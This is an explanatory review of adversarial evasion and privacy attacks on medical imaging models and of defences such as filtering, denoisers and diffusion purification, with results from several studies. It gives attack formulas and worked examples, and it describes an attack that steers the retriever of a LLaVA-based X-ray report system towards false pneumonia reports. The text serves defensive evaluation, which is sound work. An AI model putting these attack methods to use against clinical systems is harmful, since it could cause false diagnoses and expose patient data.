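# Input preprocessing, uncertainty estimation and private training as defences for diagnostic deep learning, and how well they have been tested

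## What attacks are these defences meant to stop?

Diagnostic deep learning uses neural networks to read X-rays, scans, tissue slides, photographs of the retina and heart traces. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training algorithm sets by working through thousands of examples with known answers. Some of these systems are already in clinical use. The first to win marketing approval from the US Food and Drug Administration detects diabetic retinopathy, which is eye damage from diabetes (Dong, Chen and colleagues, *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, 2024).

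Diagnostic deep learning models face two kinds of attack. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input at prediction time, often too slightly for a person to see, so that the model gives a wrong output. Proposed defences include cleaning the input before the model reads it and measuring the model's uncertainty so that doubtful cases go to a clinician. In a privacy attack, someone uses the model, its outputs or its training updates to learn about the patients whose records it was trained on. Proposed defences include training with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change the distribution of a computation's results.

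### Diagnostic models and their attackers

A diagnostic classifier takes an image and returns a label, usually with a probability. For a lung nodule, it might return "malignant, 0.93". A segmentation model returns a map the same size as the image, marking the pixels that belong to a tumour or an organ. *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022) describes how developers train both. The training algorithm passes an image through the network and compares the output with the correct answer using a loss function, whose value grows with the error. It then works backwards to find the gradient, which gives the direction and rate of change in the loss as each parameter changes, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss.

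An evasion attack uses gradients, as training does. The attacker holds the model's parameters fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's pixels, and changes the pixels to increase the loss. The altered image is called an adversarial example.

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses these properties to classify attacks on predictive models. An evasion attacker wants the model to give a false output and must be able to change the image it receives. A privacy attacker wants information about the training data and may need only to submit queries and read the answers. NIST treats poisoning, the corruption of training data, as a separate category.

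### How an evasion attack works

Write x for the image, y for its correct label, f for the model and L for the loss. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with no pixel changing by more than ε.

The number ε is the perturbation budget. Researchers most often measure the change by the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel, though other distances are possible. Dong and colleagues point out that to attack a segmentation model, the attacker only has to swap in the loss for that task. An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

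The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) solves the problem roughly, in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of L with respect to the pixels. The attacker uses its sign to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel, then changes every pixel's value by the full budget.

Suppose a model takes a two-pixel image, computes a score z = 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 1, and reports disease if the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is above 0.5. A diseased patient's image has pixel values (0.60, 0.40), on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is 0.20 and the probability is 0.55, so the model correctly reports disease. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the pixels is (−1.80, 1.35), so the signs are (−1, +1). An attacker with a budget of 0.05 therefore darkens the first pixel and brightens the second, changing the image to (0.55, 0.45). The score falls to −0.15 and the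 probability to 0.46, so the model now reports that the patient is healthy.

This is easier with real images because small changes to many pixels add up. A chest X-ray reduced to 256 × 256 has 65,536 pixels. If a linear model gave each pixel a weight of magnitude 0.01, changes of at most 0.001 per pixel could move the score by about 0.66, nearly twice the shift in the two-pixel case. Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced FGSM, attributed neural networks' vulnerability largely to their near-linear behaviour in high dimensions.

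Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride α, and after each step clips the image back inside the budget:

xᵢ₊₁ = clip(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xᵢ), y))).

With α = 0.02, the two-pixel image moves to (0.58, 0.42), then to (0.56, 0.44), where the diagnosis flips. A third step would take it past the budget to (0.54, 0.46), so clipping moves it back to (0.55, 0.45). FGSM reached the same point because the signs of a linear model's gradient never change. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image moves, and PGD usually finds a more damaging change within the same budget by recomputing it.

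### What the attacker knows

Computing the gradient in both formulas requires the model's parameters. An attack by someone who has them is called a white-box attack. NIST describes this level of access as an assumption suited to worst-case testing, and also applies the term to adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. White-box attacks have had severe effects on medical models. In one experiment reported in AuntMinnie's *Is artificial intelligence vulnerable to cyberattacks?*, PGD cut a chest X-ray classifier's accuracy from 94.9% to zero, and the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was 100%.

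A black-box attacker doesn't have the model's parameters but can work around this in two ways. The first is to query the model. In the two-pixel example, raising the first pixel by 0.01 lifts the probability of disease from 0.55 to 0.56, so the attacker can infer that darkening that pixel should lower it. Testing the pixels of an X-ray one at a time would take tens of thousands of queries for each step, so practical attacks change many pixels together and estimate the gradient from the responses. They still need repeated access to the model, which an operator can limit or monitor.

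The other way is a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, or surrogate, computes adversarial examples on it, and submits them to the target, hoping that both models will make the same mistakes. In the experiment above, the black-box version of PGD reduced the classifier's accuracy to 15.1%. Whether an outsider could do as well depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target.

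Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) measured that dependence in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*. Their attacker could change images at prediction time but could not query the target or see its parameters. They used 88,702 retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 conditions, and 327,680 patches of lymph node tissue for spread of breast cancer. For each dataset, they trained two standard network architectures, Inception-v3 and Densenet-121. Some networks started from random parameters, while others used a common shortcut in medical imaging, pre-training on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs. They also split the patients in half so that the target and surrogate could learn from different people.

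They fixed the budget at 0.02 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, or one per cent of the full range, because larger changes became visible. To check that the perturbation's pattern, and not just its size, caused the damage, they shuffled the same pixel changes into random positions. On the retinal images, FGSM at this budget lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.44, while the shuffled version lowered it only to 0.85.

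The scores are areas under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. Random guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value near 0 means the model ranks almost every pair the wrong way round. The figures below are averages across FGSM and PGD and both architectures.

| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
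| Random start, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random start, same architecture, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Random start, same architecture, different patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Random start, different architecture, different patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Pre-trained, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pre-trained, same architecture, same data | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pre-trained, different architecture, same data | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

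An attacker without the target's training data does noticeably worse, even when the substitute data come from the same source. Earlier medical studies of black-box attacks may therefore overstate the attacker's success, since Bortsova and colleagues found that they had all trained target and surrogate on the same data. On retinal images, where pre-training improved accuracy most, it also made attacks transfer almost perfectly. The researchers attribute this to pre-trained networks keeping some of the features they learned from ImageNet, which leaves their decision boundaries close together. On lymph node tissue, pre-training did not improve accuracy but made the models harder to attack.

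Keeping the training data private did not protect the pre-trained eye models. When the target was trained on a tenth of one half of the patients and the surrogate on the other half, the target's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13 if the two models had the same architecture, and to 0.45 if they did not. The AUC of randomly initialised targets trained on the same amount of data barely changed, but the retinal model's was only 0.61 before the attack, so it had little performance to lose.

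The "different patients" in the experiment came from the same public collection. A real outsider's images would probably differ more, which might weaken the attack, although an attacker with query access could improve on these results. In the first study, the researchers judged by eye whether a change was visible, and they recommend a blinded study with medical experts. Ma and colleagues claimed from white-box tests that medical models are easier to attack than models of everyday photographs. The first study's results qualify that claim, because in the black-box setting the changes became visible before the attacks reached full strength. *LatAtk*, a method from late 2025, concentrates its changes on the lesion to make them transfer better.

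### Privacy attacks

In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a given person's record was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident on examples they were trained on, so in a simple version the attacker checks whether the model's confidence on the record exceeds a threshold. Confirming membership can reveal a diagnosis, such as HIV if every patient in the training set attended an HIV clinic.

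Model inversion tries to recover information about the training data from the model. The attacker starts with a blank or random image and adjusts it until the model assigns it to a chosen class or person with high confidence. The result is often a typical member of the class rather than a real patient's scan, but it can expose an individual's features if the class contains only one person or the model has memorised a few examples.

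Gradient inversion is an attack on federated learning, in which several hospitals train a model together. Each hospital keeps its images and sends only parameter updates to a central server, but anyone who sees an update can search for an image that would have produced it. For the two-pixel model, this takes only simple division. The patient's image gives a gradient of (−0.27, −0.18) for the two weights and −0.45 for the constant term, and dividing each weight's gradient by the constant term's gradient returns the original pixels, (0.60, 0.40). Deep networks and large batches of images make recovery harder and less exact.

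### How realistic is the threat?

Money is the most obvious motive. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2015 estimate that fraud and error consumed about 6% of world health spending, or $455 billion. They describe how providers and insurers already manipulate diagnostic codes to change payments, and how a company could bias a drug trial in which a model reads the end point from scans. Levy and colleagues add revenge, terrorism, ransom, and patients' desire for earlier treatment. Prosecutions show that the financial motive is common. US authorities charged 455 people in one crackdown on healthcare fraud in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *How Greedy Medics Used the Homeless, the Dead and Anxious Teen Athletes* (2026). But a fraudster who can file a false code has little need for an adversarial example. Bortsova and colleagues reply that an altered image could be harder to detect than an altered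 code. That would be an advantage only if insurers or regulators accepted a model's reading as final.

An attacker also needs access to the images. Hospitals keep scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), and these archives have a poor security record. In 2019 a researcher at Ben-Gurion University entered a hospital's radiology department after hours and got into its PACS network in under 30 seconds, according to The Week's *Researchers hack CT scans to create fake cancers in imaging* (2019). A 2020 investigation found more than 45 million medical images open to anyone on over 2,000 unprotected servers. Read access is not enough for an evasion attack, however, because the attacker has to put the altered image in place before the model reads it. New connections between systems add places where an attacker could do this. In NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Deployment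 Platform Pilot*, hospital trusts send images to a shared platform, which forwards them to a vendor's product and collects the results. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) treats tampering along such a route as a theoretical possibility that may matter more as hospitals connect AI to their archives and cloud services.

Researchers disagree about how much an attacker would know about the model. *CoRPA* (2025), which presents a black-box attack on chest X-ray models, rates access to a medical model's internals as very unlikely. Levy and colleagues think such access is feasible, since an attacker can buy a commercial product and extract the network from it. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) argues that real attackers face more constraints than white-box tests assume, but that open architectures and transfer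 make attacks easier. The AUC figures above support this middle view, since a pre-trained eye model built from public parts is an easy target and a randomly initialised model with private data and an unfamiliar architecture is much harder to attack.

An intruder who can write to the archive may not need invisible noise, because they can add or remove a tumour and so deceive the radiologist as well as the model. The Ben-Gurion researchers did this with CT scans in 2019, and UPMC (2021) described a simulated attack in which a University of Pittsburgh team fooled both an AI model and breast radiologists with falsified mammograms. A defence that filters out faint noise cannot restore a tumour that an intruder has removed. In 2021 Bortsova and colleagues thought small perturbations were the likelier method, because convincing fakes were hard to make, but that argument has weakened. RSNA's *Deepfake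 X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study of radiographs generated by GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. Of the 17 radiologists who took part, only 41% suspected fakes before learning the study's purpose, and once they knew, they told real from synthetic 75% of the time on average, as Dataconomy reported.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed evasion attack on a diagnostic model in clinical use. AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026), an unsigned web page, describes one on chest X-rays at an unnamed NHS trust, but no trust, regulator or news organisation appears to have confirmed it. Hospitals do suffer other cyberattacks. A 2024 ransomware attack on a laboratory serving King's College Hospital in London contributed to a patient's death, according to ICT&health's *What did the NHS learn after a cyberattack killed a patient?* (2026). The lack of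 confirmed evasion attacks is limited evidence that none have happened, because a successful one would leave a normal-looking scan and a wrong reading, which staff could easily mistake for an ordinary model error.

Privacy attacks need less access, since a published model or an open query service may be enough. An intruder who can copy patient records directly has no reason to infer them from a model, so the risk from these attacks is greatest where a hospital guards its records well but shares the model, or its training updates, with outsiders.

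On this evidence, the most plausible evasion attacker is an insider with a financial interest, and the least plausible is a remote stranger with full knowledge of the model. That supports testing a system in proportion to its use. According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), Wiens and colleagues took a similar position in 2019, holding that a clinical model need not survive the most powerful known attack but that nobody should deploy one without any adversarial evaluation.

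### Which defence addresses which harm

The usual baseline for defences against evasion is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked examples. At each step the algorithm searches for the worst perturbation within the budget, typically with PGD, and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed input. Formally, it minimises the average of max L(f(x + δ), y) over the parameters, where the maximum is over all δ within the budget.

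Protection against one harm does not carry over to another. Federated learning keeps images inside each hospital, but Florida Atlantic University's *Secure Yet Fragile* describes research in which privacy-preserving healthcare models of this kind were still vulnerable to adversarial attack. The table lists what each defence is meant to do, not how well it works.

| Defence | Wrong diagnosis | Unflagged wrong diagnosis | Leaked patient data |
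|---|---|---|---|
| Input preprocessing | Tries to remove the perturbation before the model reads the image | Not its purpose | Not its purpose |
| Uncertainty estimation with deferral | Leaves the model's output as it is | Tries to pass the doubtful case to a clinician | Not its purpose |
| Differentially private training, usually by DP-SGD | Not its purpose | Not its purpose | Limits what the model can reveal about any one patient |
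| Adversarial training (baseline) | Tries to make the model answer correctly despite the perturbation | Not its purpose | Not its purpose |

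## Can cleaning an image before diagnosis remove an attack?

Input preprocessing applies a cleaning step T to an image x before it reaches the model f, so the system computes f(T(x)) instead of f(x). The model does not change, so a hospital can add the step to a purchased product that it cannot retrain. In tests on medical images, preprocessing has usually recovered part of the accuracy lost to an attack, but against some attacks it has recovered no measurable amount.

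T succeeds only if it removes most of the perturbation and keeps most of the diagnostic detail, so each method depends on an assumption about how the two differ.

### Filters

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels in a small window around it. Take this 3 by 3 patch, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

| Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
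| 0.39 | **0.90** | 0.41 |
| 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Sorted, the nine values are 0.39, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.41, 0.41, 0.42, 0.42 and 0.90. The middle value is 0.41, so the filter changes the central pixel from 0.90 to 0.41. If an attacker brightened that pixel, the filter has repaired the image. But if the pixel is a microcalcification, a speck of calcium that can be an early sign of breast cancer, the filter has deleted a finding. The nine numbers are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only this patch must treat them the same way.

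With this window, a bright feature survives only where it fills at least five of the nine pixels. In an image with 0.1 mm pixels, a speck 0.2 mm across covers about four, so it disappears. A bright line one pixel wide fills three, so it disappears too.

FGSM and PGD usually change every pixel slightly rather than one pixel a lot. A filter can reduce such changes by averaging neighbouring pixels, as a Gaussian blur does. If an attack adds and subtracts 0.02 in a checkerboard pattern, a plain 3 by 3 average shrinks the change to about 0.002. But if the attack adds 0.02 to all nine pixels, the average also rises by 0.02 and the filter removes nothing. Smoothing therefore relies on the perturbation having a high spatial frequency, meaning that it varies quickly from pixel to pixel. *MANI-Pure* (2025) reports that standard attacks do concentrate their perturbations in high frequencies. However,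 an attacker could use lower frequencies instead.

A bilateral filter also averages neighbouring pixels, but gives less weight to those whose brightness differs greatly from the central pixel's. It therefore flattens faint differences and keeps sharp edges. It would keep the bright speck in the patch above, whether the speck came from calcium or from an attacker.

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial*, measured how much bilateral filtering contributes on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Under an attack with a budget of about 8/255, or 3% of the pixel range, a standard network's accuracy was 0.2%. Filtering alone raised it to 1.0%, adding random noise alone raised it to 25.5%, and adding noise and then filtering raised it to 36.5%. The researchers used the same preprocessing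 in training and testing for each network. They explain the combined gain by saying that the filter moves a perturbed image back towards normal images, while the noise moves it out of any narrow region where the attack succeeds. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 74.5% to 67.9%.

The same combination did better with adversarial training. For one large network, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, rose from 64.4% to 73.1%, and accuracy on unaltered images did not fall. Robust accuracy was still 70.9% when the attack averaged over the random noise. But a developer has to retrain the model to get these results, which gives up the main convenience of preprocessing.

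### Rounding, compression and random resizing

Bit-depth reduction, one form of a defence called feature squeezing, rounds each pixel's brightness to one of a smaller set of levels. It relies on the perturbation being small compared with the gap between levels, so that the original and altered values round to the same number.

The two-pixel example from the previous section shows how much the result depends on that gap. The attack moved the image from (0.60, 0.40) to (0.55, 0.45), and the score from 0.20 (disease) to −0.15 (healthy). Rounding to 16 levels, which lie 0.067 apart, turns the attacked image into (0.53, 0.47), which is farther from the original and lowers the score to −0.27. With four levels, the original and attacked images both become (0.67, 0.33), which scores 0.67, so the model correctly reports disease. But a healthy patient's image at (0.52, 0.48), which scored −0.36 before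 rounding, also becomes (0.67, 0.33), so the model wrongly reports disease.

Training the model on rounded images can help it adjust to them. Tripathi and Mishra tried this with COVID-19 classifiers, grouping pixel values into intervals before training. A comparison by Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, found that on chest X-rays FGSM cut accuracy by 49 points on average and PGD by 42, and that the method restored up to 37 points after FGSM and up to 45 after PGD. Guo and colleagues had earlier found that rounding, cropping and other transformations worked particularly well on everyday photographs when the network had trained on transformed images, as *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* recounts.

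JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strengths of those patterns instead of individual pixel values. The rounding is coarsest for the finest patterns, many of which round to zero. Like smoothing, this defence relies on the assumption that the attack lies in fine detail that the diagnosis doesn't need. In tests by Stalder and colleagues, JPEG compression was somewhat less effective against attacks than the bilateral filter alone. ComDefend replaces JPEG's fixed rules with a neural network that learns how to compress and rebuild images.

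Random resizing and padding shrinks or enlarges the image by a random factor, then fills the border to restore a fixed size. The attacker has tuned the perturbation to a particular grid of pixels, and after resizing it no longer lines up with that grid. This assumes that the attacker cannot predict the random factor and that the perturbation fails when it moves slightly. An attacker can make the perturbation more likely to survive resizing by optimising it over many possible sizes.

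### Learned denoisers

In a denoising autoencoder, an encoder compresses the image into a code and a decoder rebuilds an image from that code. The rebuilt image then goes to the diagnostic model. Developers can train the autoencoder on clean images alone to reproduce each one, hoping that the code will not preserve a perturbation unlike anything in those images. They can also train it on pairs of attacked and clean images, which assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in training.

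Denoisers trained on pairs of attacked and clean images have done well on everyday images. In *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained one network on several attacks and raised accuracy from near zero to an average of 72%. Their four datasets ranged from handwritten digits to photographs.

The medical results are weaker. Ashraf and colleagues trained an autoencoder on 3,000 clean chest X-rays of children and placed it in front of three classifiers that sorted images into normal, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia. Without the autoencoder, the classifiers' accuracy was 82.6% to 86% on clean images, but FGSM and PGD attacks reduced it to between 28% and 38%, about the same as guessing among three classes. The autoencoder raised accuracy by up to 13 points under FGSM and 16 under PGD, but lowered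 it by 4 points in one case. The highest accuracy on attacked images with the autoencoder was 49%.

Several details make even these gains hard to interpret. According to the published layer sizes, the autoencoder encodes each image as 100,352 numbers, twice its number of pixels, so the size of the code alone would not force the network to discard anything. The attacks did as much damage at a budget of 0.001 as at 0.4, which is strange given that the second budget is 400 times larger. The class-weighted recall listed for clean images is between 0.33 and 0.38, although it should equal the accuracy, which is more than 80%. Ashraf and colleagues also did not report accuracy on clean images passed through the autoencoder, which a hospital would need to know before installing it.

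A learned denoiser can also lower accuracy. Kansal and colleagues tested one on COVID-19 classifiers, and it raised accuracy by up to 74 points against white-box attacks. However, Ashraf and colleagues report that in black-box tests one version made no difference and the other two lowered accuracy by 26 and 31 points. A denoiser is itself a neural network and can distort an image that differs from its training examples.

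Generative adversarial networks can also rebuild an image. These systems train a network that produces images against a second network that detects artificial ones. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying medical images with generative adversarial networks*, report that their method compared favourably with adversarial training and other purification methods under standard attacks on several medical datasets. They describe it as the first use of adversarial purification in medical image analysis, but researchers had tested diffusion purification on chest X-rays in 2025.

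### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in small steps. During training, developers add random noise to clean images and teach a network to estimate what they added. Diffusion purification uses such a network in two stages. First the system adds noise to the incoming image:

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z.

Here z is a fresh random number for each pixel, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a is a setting between 0 and 1, with lower values adding more noise. The system then runs the denoising network step by step until the noise is gone, and passes the result to the classifier.

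With a = 0.9, an attack that darkened a pixel by 0.05 leaves a difference of only 0.047, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. The noise hides the whole perturbation less easily than it hides the change to one pixel, because small changes to many pixels add up. The defence therefore depends heavily on the second stage, in which the network rebuilds the image from what it has learned about normal images. The method assumes that the attacked image is unlikely and that the nearest likely image has the right diagnosis.

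Nie and colleagues, who introduced DiffPure, proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images grow more alike as the noise increases. However, as Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD*, the proof does not guarantee that the rebuilt image belongs to the same class as the original. With too much noise, an image can be rebuilt as a convincing member of another class, which they call purification error. In medicine, a diseased scan could come back looking healthy.

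Nguyen and colleagues use more noise than earlier methods but correct the image during denoising so that it ends up neither too close to the input nor too far from it. On ImageNet photographs, with an attack budget of 4/255, they reached a robust accuracy of 44.23%, about two points above the previous best. Purification took 1.08 seconds per image on a high-end graphics processor, against 47 seconds for the earlier leading method. If each slice of a 300-slice CT scan took as long as one of these small photographs, purifying the scan would take about five minutes instead of nearly four hours. Speed is becoming a smaller obstacle, but classifiers protected by the new method still got more than half of the attacked photographs wrong.

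Purification also appears not to work by bringing attacked images closer to their clean originals, as is usually assumed. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) found that on CIFAR-10 it moved them further away, even though it made them easier to classify correctly. The distance from the originals, calculated as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, rose from 1.08 to 3.64. Structural similarity, a score on which 1 means identical, fell from 0.965 to 0.796.

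Liu and Wei trace the protection to two other sources. The first is compression. When the random noise is held fixed, purification brings slightly different versions of an image closer together, reducing their spread from about 1.00 to 0.24, so a small perturbation changes the output less. The second is the randomness itself, which interferes with the attacker's gradient calculations. Estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the original 70.6% to about 46% when other researchers calculated the gradients more carefully, and to 16.8% when they also fixed the noise. Much of the apparent protection therefore came from the difficulty of finding an attack, which depends on the attacker's skill.

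Purification also depends on the kind of change that the attacker makes. Standard methods suit perturbations that the attacker adds to the pixel values, as *NAPPure* (2025) argues. Its ImageNet experiments compared DiffPure across four types of alteration:

| Type of alteration | Robust accuracy without defence | Robust accuracy with DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes added to pixels | 0% | 46.9% |
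| A patch covering part of the image | 7.8% | 43.0% |
| A blur or similar local mixing of pixels | 11.3% | 20.8% |
| Small shifts in the positions of pixels | 0% | 7.8% |

NAPPure estimates the alteration together with the clean image, and raised the average across the four types from 29.6% to 37.8%. The differences matter for medicine because attackers can imitate equipment faults. For example, Tian and colleagues attacked chest X-ray models with smooth changes in brightness across the image instead of pixel noise. A smoothing filter would leave these changes almost untouched.

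### An experiment on thyroid ultrasound

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) compared three ways of cleaning images on the same model and the same attacked images. The model outlines thyroid nodules (lumps in the thyroid gland). The dataset contained 17,412 ultrasound frames of 192 nodules from 167 patients, and the researchers tested on 31 nodules from patients who were not in the training data. They first shrank each frame from 802 × 1054 pixels to 256 × 256, merging about 13 pixels into one, which removed some fine detail before any defence was applied.

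The main measure of the outlines' accuracy was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the radiologist's, divided by the sum of the two areas. If each outline covers 1,000 pixels and they share 760, Dice is 0.76, which was the model's average on unaltered images.

The attacker could submit images and see the resulting outlines, but did not know the model's parameters or architecture. Each attack could use 500 queries per clip to search for the perturbation that lowered the Dice score most. It measured Dice against the radiologist's outline, which a real attacker might not have.

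The first attack imitated speckle, the grainy texture that interfering echoes produce in ultrasound. It located the edge of the model's outline, generated noise with the statistics of speckle, concentrated that noise near the edge, and multiplied the image by it. The second attack split the image into wave patterns of different spatial frequencies, randomly shifted those in a middle band, and reassembled the image. That band carries much of the texture of tissue.

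The speckle attack lowered average Dice from 0.76 to 0.47, with drops for individual nodules ranging from 0.04 to 0.78. The altered images had a structural similarity of 0.94 to the originals. The frequency attack was more visible, with a similarity of 0.82, and lowered Dice only to 0.65.

Dietrich and McShannon then ran the attacked images through each defence:

- Randomised preprocessing made five copies of the image, each with a random change of size of up to 10% and a random blur, and averaged the model's outputs.
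- Denoising applied a fixed Gaussian blur and then a 3 by 3 median filter.
- The stochastic ensemble made five copies with random shifts, blur, noise and changes in size and brightness, and gave more weight to pixels on which the outputs agreed. It is related to voting over noisy copies, which the next section covers.

The table gives average Dice (higher is better) and HD95 (lower is better). HD95 measures boundary error as the 95th-percentile distance, in pixels, between the two outlines.

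| Defence | Dice, unaltered | Dice, speckle attack | Dice, frequency attack | HD95, unaltered | HD95, speckle attack | HD95, frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 32.9 | 47.6 | 40.9 |
| Randomised preprocessing | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 37.1 | 48.3 | 43.7 |
| Denoising | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 40.8 | 49.6 | 48.5 |
| Stochastic ensemble | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 37.3 | 49.1 | 43.3 |

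The defences raised Dice by 0.08 to 0.10 under the speckle attack, recovering 28% to 36% of the drop the attack caused. All three gains were statistically significant. Denoising gave the largest gain, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily, so 31 nodules are too few to rank the methods.

No defence significantly improved Dice against the frequency attack. For randomised preprocessing, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.03 to a gain of 0.07. It could still have a useful benefit, since a gain of 0.07 would recover more than half of the 0.11 lost to the attack. But the result is consistent with how smoothing works, because the perturbation lay in the same frequencies as normal tissue texture and a filter could not remove one without the other.

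On unaltered images, the defences raised the boundary error (HD95) from 32.9 pixels to between 37.1 and 40.8, an increase of 13% to 24%. This suggests that the loss of performance was not negligible, although Dietrich and McShannon call it so because Dice changed by no more than about 0.003. Under attack, HD95 was also slightly higher with every defence than with none. The researchers did not test these differences for significance, and HD95 varied widely between nodules, but it was higher with a defence in all nine comparisons.

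Precision and recall help explain why Dice stayed level. Precision is the share of the marked area that is nodule, and recall is the share of the nodule that the model marks. On unaltered images, denoising lowered precision from 0.81 to 0.76 and raised recall from 0.76 to 0.81. The model was drawing larger outlines, which took in more nodule but also more healthy tissue, and the two effects cancelled out in Dice. Some of the apparent recovery from the speckle attack may have the same cause. That attack made the model miss nodule tissue, and a defence that enlarges every outline would recover some of it even if the perturbation remained. On the attacked images, denoising did raise recall much more (from 0.52 to 0.66) than precision (from 0.58 to 0.60).

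These results probably overstate how well the defences work, because the researchers created the attacked images once, against the undefended model, and did not adapt them to the defences. They consider this realistic when a hospital adds a defence without telling anyone, but acknowledge that an adaptive attack, or one allowed more queries, could do more damage.

### An experiment on written X-ray reports

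Some newer diagnostic systems write a report instead of returning a label. A retriever searches a library for medical texts that match the patient's X-ray, and a general model writes the report using those texts. In *Medusa*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked such systems by changing the X-ray so that the retriever matched it with reports of the wrong disease. They built the perturbations on surrogate models.

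The test used 100 chest X-rays that the system had consistently reported as normal, and an attack counted as successful if the new report diagnosed pneumonia. Another language model classified the reports. Its classifications matched those of medically trained annotators on 96.6% of a separate sample of 500.

Shang and colleagues then placed four defences in front of the system. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded with each of two report-writing models, the medically trained LLaVA-Med and the general-purpose LLaVA.

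| Defence | LLaVA-Med | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 52% | 51% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 55% | 51% |
| ComDefend | 57% | 44% |
| DiffPure | 43% | 39% |

DiffPure did best with both models, but the attack still produced a false diagnosis in about two out of five cases. The benefit of each defence is less certain, because Shang and colleagues do not state which retriever or budget they used for these results. With no defence and a budget of 8/255, the attack on LLaVA-Med succeeded 63%, 66% or 98% of the time, depending on the retriever. If the defended tests used that budget, DiffPure prevented between about 20 and 55 successes per 100 attempts. The comparison also omits the defences' effect on unattacked X-rays, so a defence could have scored well by blurring away signs of pneumonia, even in patients who had it.

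Purification has also shown some benefit in federated learning. The Florida Atlantic University researchers tested two defences on tissue slides, CT images and kidney cells. CLIPure cleans the model's internal representation of the image instead of the pixels, while the other defence adds a small counter-perturbation to the image. Both reduced the damage, but CLIPure did so more consistently across datasets and attack strengths.

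### The cost to diagnostic detail

Like perturbations, many signs of disease are small, faint or both. The diffusion formula shows which ones are most at risk of being removed. Suppose a lesion is 0.05 brighter than its surroundings. With a = 0.9, the difference shrinks to 0.047 and each pixel gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. Averaging over a mass of 400 pixels reduces the noise to 0.016, so the lesion still stands out. Averaging over a speck of four pixels reduces it only to 0.16, more than three times the difference. The denoising network then has little evidence of the speck and fills in the area with whatever was common in its training images. If those came mostly from healthy people, it will tend to replace the speck with healthy-looking tissue.

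Studies of everyday photographs have found related damage. According to Pei, in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, existing purification methods harm all spatial frequencies, including those that the attack barely touched. Pei therefore carries over low-frequency content from the incoming image, which attacks damage less. *MANI-Pure* instead concentrates the added noise in the frequencies that attacks affect most. Both methods should preserve the overall shape of an organ, but they give less protection to a microcalcification or a hairline fracture, because its signal lies largely in the same high frequencies as the attack.

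None of the medical experiments above measured how many lesions disappeared during cleaning. The closest measurement is the thyroid study's boundary error, which covers only nodules large enough to outline. Dice and overall accuracy can both fail to reveal the loss, because a filter that erased every tiny calcification would barely change the score on a dataset in which few patients have them. To detect it, researchers would need to report sensitivity separately for small and faint lesions, before and after cleaning, on unattacked images.

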